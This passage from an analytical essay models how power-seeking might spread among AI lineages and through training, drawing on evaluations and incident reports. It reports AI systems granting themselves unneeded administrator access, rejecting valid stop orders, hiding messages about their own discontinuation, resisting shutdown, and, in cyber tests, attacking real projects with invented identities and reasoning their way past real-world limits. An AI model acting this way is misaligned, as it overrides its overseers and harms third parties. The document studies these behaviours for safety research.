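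Releases within a single family are a better guide. Epoch AI's published data include five successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between August 2025 and May 2026, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8, which is about one every two and a half months. That supports the lower end of Lo and Zhao's range of three months to a year, at least for leading commercial models. This is still a rough guide, because companies keep old versions running and some releases change little.

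More frequent releases do not necessarily speed up selection. The table above assumes a fixed growth advantage per cycle, so a lineage that gains 10 percent on its rivals every three months gains 46 percent in a year. That makes sense if customers choose again with each release. If they change suppliers only when annual contracts expire, the advantage may be 10 percent a year however many versions appear in the meantime. With three-month cycles, this is about 2.4 percent per cycle, and the type needs 193 cycles, the same 48 years as before. Forecasters therefore need to measure the growth advantage and the cycle length over the same period.

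### Luck with only a few lineages

So far every lineage has grown at exactly its expected fitness. In a real market, lineages also gain or lose computing power for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Suppose that A, B and C all have an expected fitness of 1.2, so that power-seeking has no effect on growth, but C's maker wins a large government contract and C grows by a factor of 1.5. The covariance between fitness and power-seeking is then 0.022, and the average score rises from 0.23 to 0.248. If A's maker had won the contract instead, the average would have fallen to 0.216.

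Such accidents cancel out when there are many lineages of similar size. To judge how many there are in effect, one can divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares. For A, B and C this gives

1/(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6

This effective number of lineages is the number of equal-sized lineages that would be as concentrated as the actual ones. It falls as one lineage takes over, reaching 1.1 after ten cycles of the original example.

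Suppose luck changes each lineage's growth independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the original shares and scores, luck typically moves the average power-seeking score up or down by about 0.016 in a cycle. This is less than half of the 0.042 that selection adds in the first cycle of the original example, but power-seeking and growth were almost perfectly correlated in that example. With a correlation of 0.1, selection adds only about 0.004, and the typical change from luck is four times as large. With a hundred lineages of equal size and the same spread of scores, luck would typically move the average by about 0.003.

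Selection always pushes in the same direction, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of cycles. Lucky and unlucky cycles partly cancel, so the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao prove a similar result for the relative size of two competing types. If the shares in the example stayed roughly constant, a push of 0.004 per cycle would need about 16 cycles to match the typical effect of luck, or four years if each cycle lasted three months. A rise in average power-seeking over one or two cycles would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the market rewarded it.

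Running more copies of each model does not solve the problem of chance. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* shows that when chance events affect all individuals with the same trait equally, the size of the effects depends on how common each type is, not on the number of individuals. For example, if a model's maker raises its price, ten million copies can all lose their customers at once.

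Luck can also strengthen selection on average. In the smallest example in the same paper, one individual leaves either no descendants or one, while another with a different trait leaves one or two, and each outcome is equally likely. In a very large population split evenly between these types, the fitter type's share would rise by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. With just one individual of each type, the expected rise is 7/24, or about 0.29. It is larger because selection changes the average trait more when the population grows little, and a small population is more likely to have such generations.

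### Shared shocks and compounding growth

Large swings in growth lower a lineage's expected share of computing power, even when its average growth matches its rivals'. Suppose two lineages each hold half of all computing power. One multiplies its computing power by 1.2 each cycle, while the other multiplies its own by 1.8 or 0.6 with equal probability, which also averages 1.2. The volatile lineage's share rises to 60 percent after a good cycle and falls to 33 percent after a bad one, so its expected share after one cycle is only 46.7 percent.

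The handicap gets worse over many cycles because growth multiplies. After one good and one bad cycle, the volatile lineage is 1.08 times its original size (1.8 × 0.6), while the steady one is 1.44 times its original size. The average logarithm of fitness, which biologists usually express as the geometric mean, determines long-run growth. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that investors know the same principle as the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising a portfolio's growth rate. It adds that the principle is more compelling in biology, because it is optimal for investors only if they have one particular attitude to risk.

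This can reverse the result for A, B and C. Suppose C still grows by a factor of 1.7 in four cycles out of five, but in the fifth a security failure forces its maker to withdraw so many copies that C shrinks to a fifth of its size. C's average fitness is 1.40, above B's 1.2. Yet over five cycles C grows by a factor of 1.7⁴ × 0.2, or 1.67, and B by 1.2⁵, or 2.49. In the long run B takes over, and the average power-seeking score approaches B's 0.2 instead of C's 0.6. The average score might still rise for several cycles first if the failure does not come early.

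The reversal depends on the failure hitting all of C's copies together. If each copy faced an independent one-in-five risk, about a fifth of them would fail each cycle, and C would grow by a factor of 1.40 every cycle and overtake B. Lo and Zhao expect shared failures to be important for AI because the copies in a lineage have the same weights, data and infrastructure. A flaw in one copy is usually present in all of them, and a regulator's ban would also apply to all of them.

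### How slow can selection be?

An appendix to the paper on coexistence examines the speed of selection when shocks of this kind occur. Lo and Zhao contrast helpful actions with "self-directed" ones, which put all of a lineage's resources into its own growth. Self-directed is broader than power-seeking, since a model can use an approved budget entirely for its maker's benefit. They show that the fastest-growing type, if it starts out behind, needs on average at least

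ln(1/z₀)/(difference in average log fitness)

cycles to overtake another, where z₀ is its initial size relative to the other's. For a type that starts at 1 percent of a two-type population, z₀ is 1/99. If both types grow steadily and one has a 10 percent advantage, the minimum is the same 48 cycles as before.

Selection can be abrupt in the model. In one simulation, six equally common types devote between 0 and 100 percent of their actions to helping humans. After a failure, humans restore only helpful systems, and lineages cannot restore themselves. So the fully self-directed type, which never helps humans, grows fastest in normal cycles but disappears in the first shared failure.

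At other times selection takes decades. Lo and Zhao consider what happens when developers stop penalising self-directed systems and humans no longer favour helpful ones. If helping uses 5 percent of resources, the ratio of a fully helpful type to a fully self-directed one falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077, of its starting value in 50 cycles. They describe this as rapid erosion, but a helpful type that starts with 99 percent of the population still has 88 percent after those 50 cycles and falls to half after about 90. With three-month cycles, that takes more than 22 years.

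Another set of simulations starts with 101 types, whose share of helpful actions ranges from 0 to 100 percent in one-point steps. For 40 cycles, developers penalise self-directed actions and reward helpful ones, and then both policies end. When humans restore systems after failures, they still favour helpful ones, though in some cases imperfectly. Lo and Zhao ran 500 random sequences of failures for each of three combinations of failure risk, cost and accuracy. With 50 AI cycles to a human generation, an average of at least 87 percent of actions remained helpful during the first human generation. In the long run, selection favoured helpful shares of only 48, 20 and 38 percent in the three combinations. The median time to come within five percentage points of these shares ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles, and 600 cycles would take 150 years even if each lasted only three months.

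These times are so long partly because the last remaining types grow at almost the same rate. In the companion paper, Lo and Zhao show for a related model that the growth a lineage loses is roughly proportional to the square of its distance from the best behaviour. A lineage half as far away has about a quarter of the disadvantage, so selection takes much longer to remove it. The simulations also leave out new variation, which could introduce a type that grows much faster than the others.

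Lo and Zhao chose the parameters to illustrate, not to forecast, because nobody has a good estimate of how often whole lineages fail. Their simulations show why a stable average is weak evidence of safety. One human generation after the controls ended, most behaviour was still helpful in all three cases, even though in one of them selection would eventually leave only a fifth of behaviour helpful.

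## How much do AI lineages differ, and how much is inherited?

The speed of selection depends on how much lineages differ in power-seeking, how much they differ in growth, and how much of a model's behaviour its successors inherit. The examples so far used invented numbers for all three. Since 2025, researchers have run the same behavioural tests on many developers' models, and companies' revenues give a rough idea of growth. There is much less evidence on inheritance.

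### Differences in power-seeking

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for behavior close to power-seeking as defined here. The researchers gave seven models from four developers the job of running a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in one continuous session, and the researchers repeated the session ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 400 tasks per model. They chose tasks in which extra power might help a model but was not necessary. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor would count as seeking power if it also gave itself unrestricted administrator access. A second AI model judged the transcripts and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of the flags, leaving 40 cases, or 1.4 percent of all tasks.

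The corrected rates ranged from 0 percent for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for most of that spread. Without it the standard deviation is 0.5 points, hardly more than the 0.4 points that chance would produce if the other six models all had the same true rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is also doubtful, because the model often began the next task in the queue before being asked, guessing the instructions from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its flagged behaviour to such hallucinations.

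The same seven models differed far more in how they reacted to an order to stop. During the sessions, the researchers sent a security alert with a valid code, ordering the model to abandon its task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts. It argued that they came from an impostor because they arrived as user messages, although the researchers had no other way to message it mid-session. Average resistance scores ranged from 0 for two models to 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their standard deviation was 0.25, about 14 times the figure for power-seeking.

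Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking. A model that keeps working on a system after a valid order to stop is keeping access that its principals have withdrawn, which would meet the definition of power-seeking used here. But a model that sincerely suspects an impostor may be trying to protect its principals. Claude Opus 4.6 has by far the highest score if its refusals count as power-seeking, and an unremarkable score otherwise.

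The largest comparison is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in eleven simulated workplaces, each of which gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. For example, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant, and a security analyst could fail to report an AI system that had copied itself out of the company. The researchers call such behaviour unsanctioned, a broader category than power-seeking. With the eleven scenarios weighted equally, the average rate of unsanctioned behaviour ranges from 1.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 40.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mean across the 23 models is 16.6 percent, with a standard deviation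 of 10 points.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 19 percent, but nearly all of its unsanctioned behaviour occurred in two of the eleven scenarios. In one, the model reviewed transcripts for cheating by copies of itself, and in the other it compiled a review of security alerts. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that some models may have misunderstood these two tasks. Without the two scenarios, GPT-4o's average falls to 3 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stays at 41 percent.

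The absolute rates are also higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because the first versions of the scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour and the researchers revised them until some appeared. They designed the study to measure how changes in a model's surroundings alter its behaviour, not to rank models, and they consider their findings on differences between models inconclusive.

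A third test, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), has 979 scenarios that each give a model a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same task. It combines each scenario with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines and a shortage of resources. One of its four subject areas is self-proliferation, which includes acquiring resources, self-copying and dominating other agents. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model then receives increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. OpenAI's o3 chose the forbidden tool least often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it most often, with a score of 79 percent.

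Small changes in wording affected these scores as much as the choice of model did. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, even though the tools' descriptions still warned of the consequences. A developer's model could therefore appear much safer or more dangerous than its rivals because of how the testers labelled the tools.

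In tests, resistance to shutdown was similarly concentrated in a few models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Some models did, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review of this evidence, argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

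Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in SysAdmin, Propensity Inference and PropensityBench, which suggests that it really did behave differently from most other models. The lowest scorer in PropensityBench, o3, had the fourth-lowest average of the 23 models in AISI's data. GPT-5.2 was less consistent, ranking second-lowest in AISI's data but second-highest in SysAdmin. A plausible standard deviation for the trait score is therefore between 0.02 and 0.1, or higher if we count refusals to stop. Lineages A, B and C in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.19.

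All these figures weight every model equally, so a model that few people use can inflate the variance. Weighting by computing power would prevent this.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

A much-publicised comparison of two more recent models was accidental. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI ran the test 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, of which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol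 2.

The count of actions exaggerates the difference between the models, because Mythos 5 had more runs and a single Mythos 5 agent took many of the 17 actions in one sustained effort. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The other five models took no unsanctioned action in their 44 combined runs.

If the runs had been independent and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol equally inclined to misbehave, chance would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. If these faults affected Mythos 5 more often,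 they would explain part of the gap, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

One behaviour did recur without such contact. iTnews, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), reported that four Mythos 5 agents independently used public tunnelling services to connect their attack tools to the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in one of 35 runs, compared with four of 43 for Mythos 5, a difference that chance would easily produce.

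The results also come from a single kind of task, which the agents attempted without the filters that protect the public versions. AISI does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Researchers would need to find the same gap on other tasks and in repeated, isolated runs to show a stable difference in power-seeking.

### How alike are the models?

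Models also have much in common. In AISI's workplace scenarios, giving a model a goal, or introducing a conflict between its goal and the company's, sometimes had a large effect on its behaviour. In 92 percent of those cases, unsanctioned behaviour increased. If most models react the same way to the same circumstances, a change in how customers use AI could raise power-seeking in all lineages at once. The Price equation would count that increase in the transmission term rather than the selection term.

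Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other most. In SysAdmin, the two GPT-5 models cheated on tests of their work far more than the others, with average scores of 0.089 and 0.084, while no other model scored above 0.03. Differences between developers account for about half of the variance in AISI's data. Most of that is due to Google's three models, two of which are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

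Models in the same family do not resemble each other in every trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a power-seeking rate of 0.8 percent in SysAdmin, a seventh of the rate for the larger model in its family. In PropensityBench, o3 had the lowest score, while o4-mini, which OpenAI released at the same time, was one of the two models most affected by the renaming of tools. Still, 23 models from four developers have much less independent variation than 23 unrelated models would. With few independent lineages, one company's decision can change the population average as much as several cycles of selection.

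### Differences in growth

No company publishes how much computing power each of its models uses, so any estimate of fitness is indirect. Revenue is the easiest proxy to find. According to unaudited figures from company statements and press reports, OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, while Anthropic's grew about sevenfold.

If this took about eight months and growth was steady, OpenAI's revenue grew by a factor of 1.30 in each three-month cycle and Anthropic's by a factor of 2.07. If the two companies were the whole population and OpenAI began with two-thirds of the revenue, mean fitness would be 1.56 and the standard deviation 0.37, or 0.235 of the mean. An even split at the start would give almost the same ratio, 0.23. The invented lineages A, B and C had a ratio of 0.22, so their differences in growth were realistic for a period as turbulent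 as this one.

Multiplying this ratio by the standard deviation of the trait score gives the most that selection could change the average score in a cycle. In AISI's workplace scenarios, the standard deviation is 10 points, so the limit is about 2.3 points every three months. In SysAdmin, the standard deviation is 1.8 points, so the limit is 0.4 points. Selection would reach these limits only if growth and power-seeking were perfectly correlated.

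Revenue can be a poor guide to computing power. A company that doubles its prices and loses no customers doubles its revenue without running more chips. Companies also give away some services and use computing power for their own research, which earns nothing directly. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month multiplied by twelve, so one exceptional month can make a company's growth look much faster than it was. A company's total revenue also combines all its models, which hides any shift from one of its lineages to another.

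Usage shares come closer to measuring individual models. Some marketplaces that route requests to many models publish how many tokens, or fragments of text, each model processes. But a large model uses more computing power per token than a small one, and a model that reasons at length before answering produces more tokens for the same work. These marketplaces also attract programmers who switch models readily, and their data omit most customers who deal directly with a developer, so fitness estimates based on them would probably exaggerate how quickly the whole market changes.

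Even an accurate measure of growth could overstate lasting differences between lineages. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families on Hugging Face followed S-shaped growth curves, with the number of models rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. A young family therefore grows proportionally faster than an old one even if both will end up the same size. Anthropic's sevenfold growth may partly reflect its smaller starting point. Selection acts on a difference in growth caused by age while it lasts, but the difference disappears as the younger lineage matures.

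### Inheritance on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues' study of Hugging Face remains the largest source of data on inheritance. They found that sibling models closely resemble each other and that a model's similarity to its ancestors declines with each generation.

To measure how often a trait changes, Laufer and colleagues compare the labels of each parent and child. The mutation rate for one pair is

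1 − (number of labels that both have)/(number of labels that either has)

and the overall rate is the average over all pairs. Suppose a parent supports English, French and German, and its child supports English, French and Spanish. They share two of four languages, so the mutation rate is 0.5. For a trait with a single value, such as a licence, the rate for a pair is 0 if parent and child match and 1 if they differ. Among 320,065 pairs, 15 percent had different licences. For the model's task, such as translation or classifying images, the rate was 23 percent.

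Licences tended to change from commercial or restrictive terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" terms, which require derivatives to stay equally open. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires developers to pass on its terms. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model nevertheless had a different licence, it was most often MIT or Apache, neither of which contains such restrictions. The twenty most common licences can be ranked so that 84 percent of the changes between them go in the same direction along the ranking.

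Children also supported fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English alone. Tasks moved from basic functions, such as extracting features from text, to translation and text generation, and then to classification and reinforcement learning. About 95 percent of task changes followed this order.

The mutation rate alone does not determine the heritability or the change in the average. Suppose half the parents have a permissive licence and half a restrictive one, and 15 percent of children differ from their parents. If the changes are random, 85 percent of the permissive parents' children are permissive, compared with 15 percent of the restrictive parents' children. The heritability is the difference between these figures, 0.70, and the permissive share of models stays at half.

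Now suppose that every change is from restrictive to permissive. All children of permissive parents are permissive, and so are 30 percent of the children of restrictive parents. The mutation rate is still 15 percent and the heritability still 0.70, but the permissive share rises from 50 to 65 percent in one generation. If power-seeking changed as one-sidedly, the transmission term could easily outweigh selection. However, the measured mutation rates describe labels, not behaviour.

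### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues obtained more direct evidence on behaviour in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent after it.

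Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after being trained on insecure computer code. The researchers again trained the student only on the teacher's number sequences, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10 percent of ordinary questions, whereas the original model gave none.

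The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why. If both models start from the same weights and the teacher has changed by one small training step, then training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any data cannot move it away from what the teacher learned, and generally moves it closer. A model with different starting weights stores its behaviour differently, so the same numbers do not carry the same information to it.

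This condition matters for selection because a hidden trait can pass down within a lineage without spreading to its competitors. That preserves the differences that selection acts on. A developer who generates training data with an old model may reproduce its power-seeking in the next one, even after deleting every example of power-seeking from the data. The condition does not apply to ordinary imitation, so a student with a different base model can still pick up power-seeking from transcripts that openly show it.

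The experiments show that such inheritance is possible, but not how much of the variation among commercial models it explains. Cloud and colleagues deliberately gave the teachers strong traits and trained the students on little besides the teachers' output. Commercial developers train a new model on many sources and then correct behaviour they dislike.

### Estimating heritability

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the heritability of a power-seeking score. AISI's data on unsanctioned behaviour allow a rough attempt at one, because the 23 models include ten pairs in which one model succeeded another in the same or a similar product line. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the eleven scenarios.

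| Predecessor | Score | Successor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 20.0 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 18.6 | GPT-4.1 | 16.8 |
| o1 | 19.0 | o3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | GPT-5.2 | 2.5 |
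| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 40.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 |

A line fitted to all ten pairs has a slope of 0.68, which would mean that about two-thirds of the differences between predecessors carry over to their successors. That figure depends almost entirely on one pair, the preview and final versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are nearly the same model. Without that pair, the slope falls to 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.5, so the remaining nine pairs are compatible with anything from almost no inheritance to almost complete inheritance.

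Four of the ten successors differ from their predecessors by more than 14 points, compared with a standard deviation of 10 points among all 23 models. Claude Sonnet's score rose by 15 points in one release and fell by 15 in the next. On average, successors scored 4 points lower than their predecessors. In this small sample, developers' changes between releases moved scores more in one step than selection could have in one cycle, which was 2.3 points at most.

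Claude Opus 4.5's apparent improvement, a drop from 24 to 2 percent, may partly reflect a better ability to recognise tests. Among the models whose reasoning AISI could read, the Claude 4.5 models most often remarked that they were in a test.

Three real incidents also suggest that behaviour can change quickly within one company's models. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three cases that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. In each, a model reached the open internet through a misconfigured test and broke into a real organisation's systems. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that its target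 was real and stopped. Three incidents cannot establish a trend, and Anthropic notes that even the prototype went further than it should have.

A proper estimate would need many more pairs. With the same scatter as in the nine pairs above, about 200 pairs would bring the standard error down to 0.1. Testers would have to give both models in each pair the same tasks, tools and safety filters, preferably on the same dates.

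They would also need to correct for unreliable scores. If half of the measured variance among predecessors is noise, a true heritability of 0.8 will appear as 0.4, because the noise does not pass to successors. Testing each model on two separate sets of scenarios would show how reliable the scores are. Using the same scenarios for both generations could inflate the heritability estimate, because a model and its successor may misunderstand the same task and so look more alike in power-seeking than they are.

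Researchers could run a behavioural test on a random sample of the hundreds of thousands of parents and children recorded on Hugging Face, whereas there are fewer than 200 pairs of leading commercial models. Some models' parentage is unrecorded or falsely reported. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check claimed parentage. The method subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and uses the difference to build a third model, which represents what changed in fine-tuning. If the claim is true, the knowledge retained in the child and the knowledge captured by the third model should together match the parent's. This requires access to both models' weights, which rules out most commercial models unless their developers cooperate.

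Such a study would give a heritability for fine-tuned open models, but the figure for commercial lineages could be higher or lower. It could be lower because a company may train a new flagship model from scratch and spend months correcting its faults, while a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples leaves most of its behaviour unchanged. It could be higher because a company can also reuse the same reward systems and training data for years, and so pass on the behaviour they produce to every model it makes.

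## Can training amplify traits that nobody rewarded?

Reward systems can also strengthen behaviour that developers never meant to reward. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If some other behaviour tends to occur in those answers, training can make it more common too.

Breeding can also amplify traits that nobody selected for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began selecting silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe a similar process in language models. They call it trait hitchhiking and use the Price equation to measure it.

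### The Price equation inside one model

Here, the population consists of every question paired with every answer the model might give. A pair's share of the population is its probability, and a pair's fitness, ω, is the factor by which a training update multiplies that probability.

| | Among lineages | Inside one model |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the population | A lineage | A question with one possible answer |
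| Share | Fraction of deployed computing power, q | Probability of the pair |
| Fitness | Growth in computing power, w | Change in probability, ω |
| Trait score | z | s |
| One step | A cycle | A training update |

The derivation is the same as for lineages, with one simplification. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, so the average of ω is exactly 1 and there is no need to divide by it. If T is the average trait score over all pairs, then

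ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The covariance is again the selection term, and it is positive if the update makes answers with high trait scores more likely. In the transmission term, Δs is how much the update changes the score of a given answer to a given question. For a trait visible in the text, Δs is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For an internal trait, such as the strength of an activity pattern in the network, Δs can be nonzero, because training can change how the model represents the same words.

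Suppose a model completes half of its tasks. It takes access it does not need in 20 percent of its successful attempts and 10 percent of its failures, so the trait level is 0.15. An update then multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by 1.2 and of every failure by 0.8. The new level is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, and the increase of 0.01 equals the covariance between the trait and the multiplier. If training continued until every attempt succeeded, without favouring one successful attempt over another, the trait would level off at 0.20. It could rise above 0.20 if training reinforced a general habit that led to more reward than the alternatives.

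### Three experiments

Soubki and colleagues' three experiments all used versions of a common training method in which the model answers each question eight times. The method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of the eight answers are correct, training pushes the model toward each correct answer with a weight of about 1.7 and away from each wrong one with a weight of about 0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, the question has no effect on training.

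The first model was just a table of probabilities for 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of earning a reward, and either had or lacked a particular trait. The researchers varied how common the trait was and its correlation with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread if the correlation was positive and declined if it was negative, although the reward was the same in every version. As with lineages, selection could not spread a trait that no answer had.

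The second experiment used a small language model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered arithmetic questions with four answer choices, and each question came with a hint such as "My guess is B." The hints were correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers tested each model on 512 other questions, with two different wrong hints per question. They calculated how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested another. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. After 100 updates, the models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect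 on the models trained with less accurate hints or with none.

The Price estimate closely matched these results. The researchers sampled answers before each update, calculated how much more or less likely the update made each one, and added up the resulting covariances. Averaged over three runs, the final estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in every version.

Copying the hint could itself raise the reward in this experiment. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, while the hint was right half the time, so always copying it doubled the expected reward compared with guessing. The model also had to answer with a single letter, so it could not work out the sum in writing. In the table experiment, by contrast, the trait did not affect the reward. Soubki and colleagues call both traits hitchhikers because neither experiment's reward explicitly targets the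 trait.

In the case of power-seeking, better training data could break the link between extra access and success if the two merely happen to occur together. But if extra access helps a model finish its tasks, training will keep favouring it for as long as the reward counts only finished tasks.

The third experiment followed internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it learned to solve school-level word problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. They chose five features that were positively correlated with correct answers before training, five that were negatively correlated and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, which kept the transmission term at zero.

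The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of the change happened in the first five of 20 updates, although the model's answers continued to improve after that. For these ten features, the predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Those figures leave out the five uncorrelated features, which mostly stayed near their starting levels.

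The researchers also repeated the experiment with all layers trainable, so that the transmission term could differ from zero. In all three runs, one feature fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Selection raised it by about 0.10, but the transmission term lowered it by about 0.15. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that training worked against the feature.

Because the Price equation holds by definition, the close agreement in these experiments shows only that the researchers sampled enough answers. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the method can account for a change only after it has happened, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. Their models were also very small, and none of the experiments measured power-seeking.

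### Why one trait moves another

Training does not adjust answers one at a time. It adjusts weights, and each weight affects a great many answers. In Frank's general formula for learning and natural selection, the change in one step is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or weights. The force f is how steeply performance rises with each of them, and the metric M is a table of numbers that converts those forces into changes in θ. The bias b covers changes that don't come directly from the current force, such as momentum from earlier updates, and ξ is random noise.

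In a population, M contains the variance of each trait and the covariance between each pair of traits. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If performance depends only on the first, with a force of 0.1, the first trait rises by 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 and the second by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Belyaev's foxes would fit this pattern if tameness and floppy ears were correlated among them.

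A single model has only one set of weights, so it has no variances. Frank's formula still applies because the training algorithm can supply M instead. In gradient descent, the simplest algorithm, each weight moves only in response to its own force. Behaviours can still change together because they depend on the same weights, so an update that improves a model's coding may also change how it responds to a security alert. The correlation between these two behaviours may not have been visible in the answers that earned the reward.

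### Joining the two levels

Training happens within a cycle, between one deployed model and its successor, so its effects appear in the transmission term for lineages. Frank derives equations for such hierarchies by applying the Price equation first to groups and then again to the members of each group. He also allows each group to go through many rounds of learning before the groups compete again. With lineages as the groups and answers as their members, the nested equation is

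Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Σₖ[Covₖ(ω, s) + Eₖ(ωΔs)])/w̄

The outer covariance and average run over lineages. The ones marked k run over the possible answers of one lineage's model at training update k, and Σₖ adds up all the updates between a model and its successor. If the trait is visible in the text, the last inner term is zero, and the equation becomes

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Σₖ Covₖ(ω, s))/w̄

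There are thus two kinds of selection. Customers and companies select among lineages, while rewards select among a model's answers.

Suppose lineages A, B and C from the earlier example each train their next model for 100 updates, and the covariance between ω and power-seeking averages 0.0005 per update. Every successor then scores 0.05 higher than its predecessor. Selection among lineages adds 0.042 as before, so the average rises from 0.23 to 0.322. Suppose also that each company finishes with safety training that lowers its model's score by 0.08. The transmission term becomes −0.03 and the average ends at 0.242. Safety training also selects among answers, but with a negative covariance. An outsider who compared only the finished models would see an improvement of 0.03 in each lineage and miss the earlier rise of 0.05.

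Selection among answers can be much faster than selection among lineages because one cycle can contain hundreds or thousands of updates. If each update raises the odds of a power-seeking answer by 2 percent, such answers grow from 1 percent to half of all answers in 232 updates. A lineage with the same advantage per cycle would need 232 cycles to grow from 1 percent to half of the population.

Whether these gains build up over several cycles depends on where each successor starts. Frank distinguishes learning that a group passes on from learning that affects only the group's own success and then disappears. If a company continues to train its deployed model, a trait that hitchhiked in one cycle carries over, and the next round can add to it. If the company returns to an earlier base model, the trait disappears with the old weights. The same reward may then produce it again in each successor,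 in which case the score stays high without rising from cycle to cycle.

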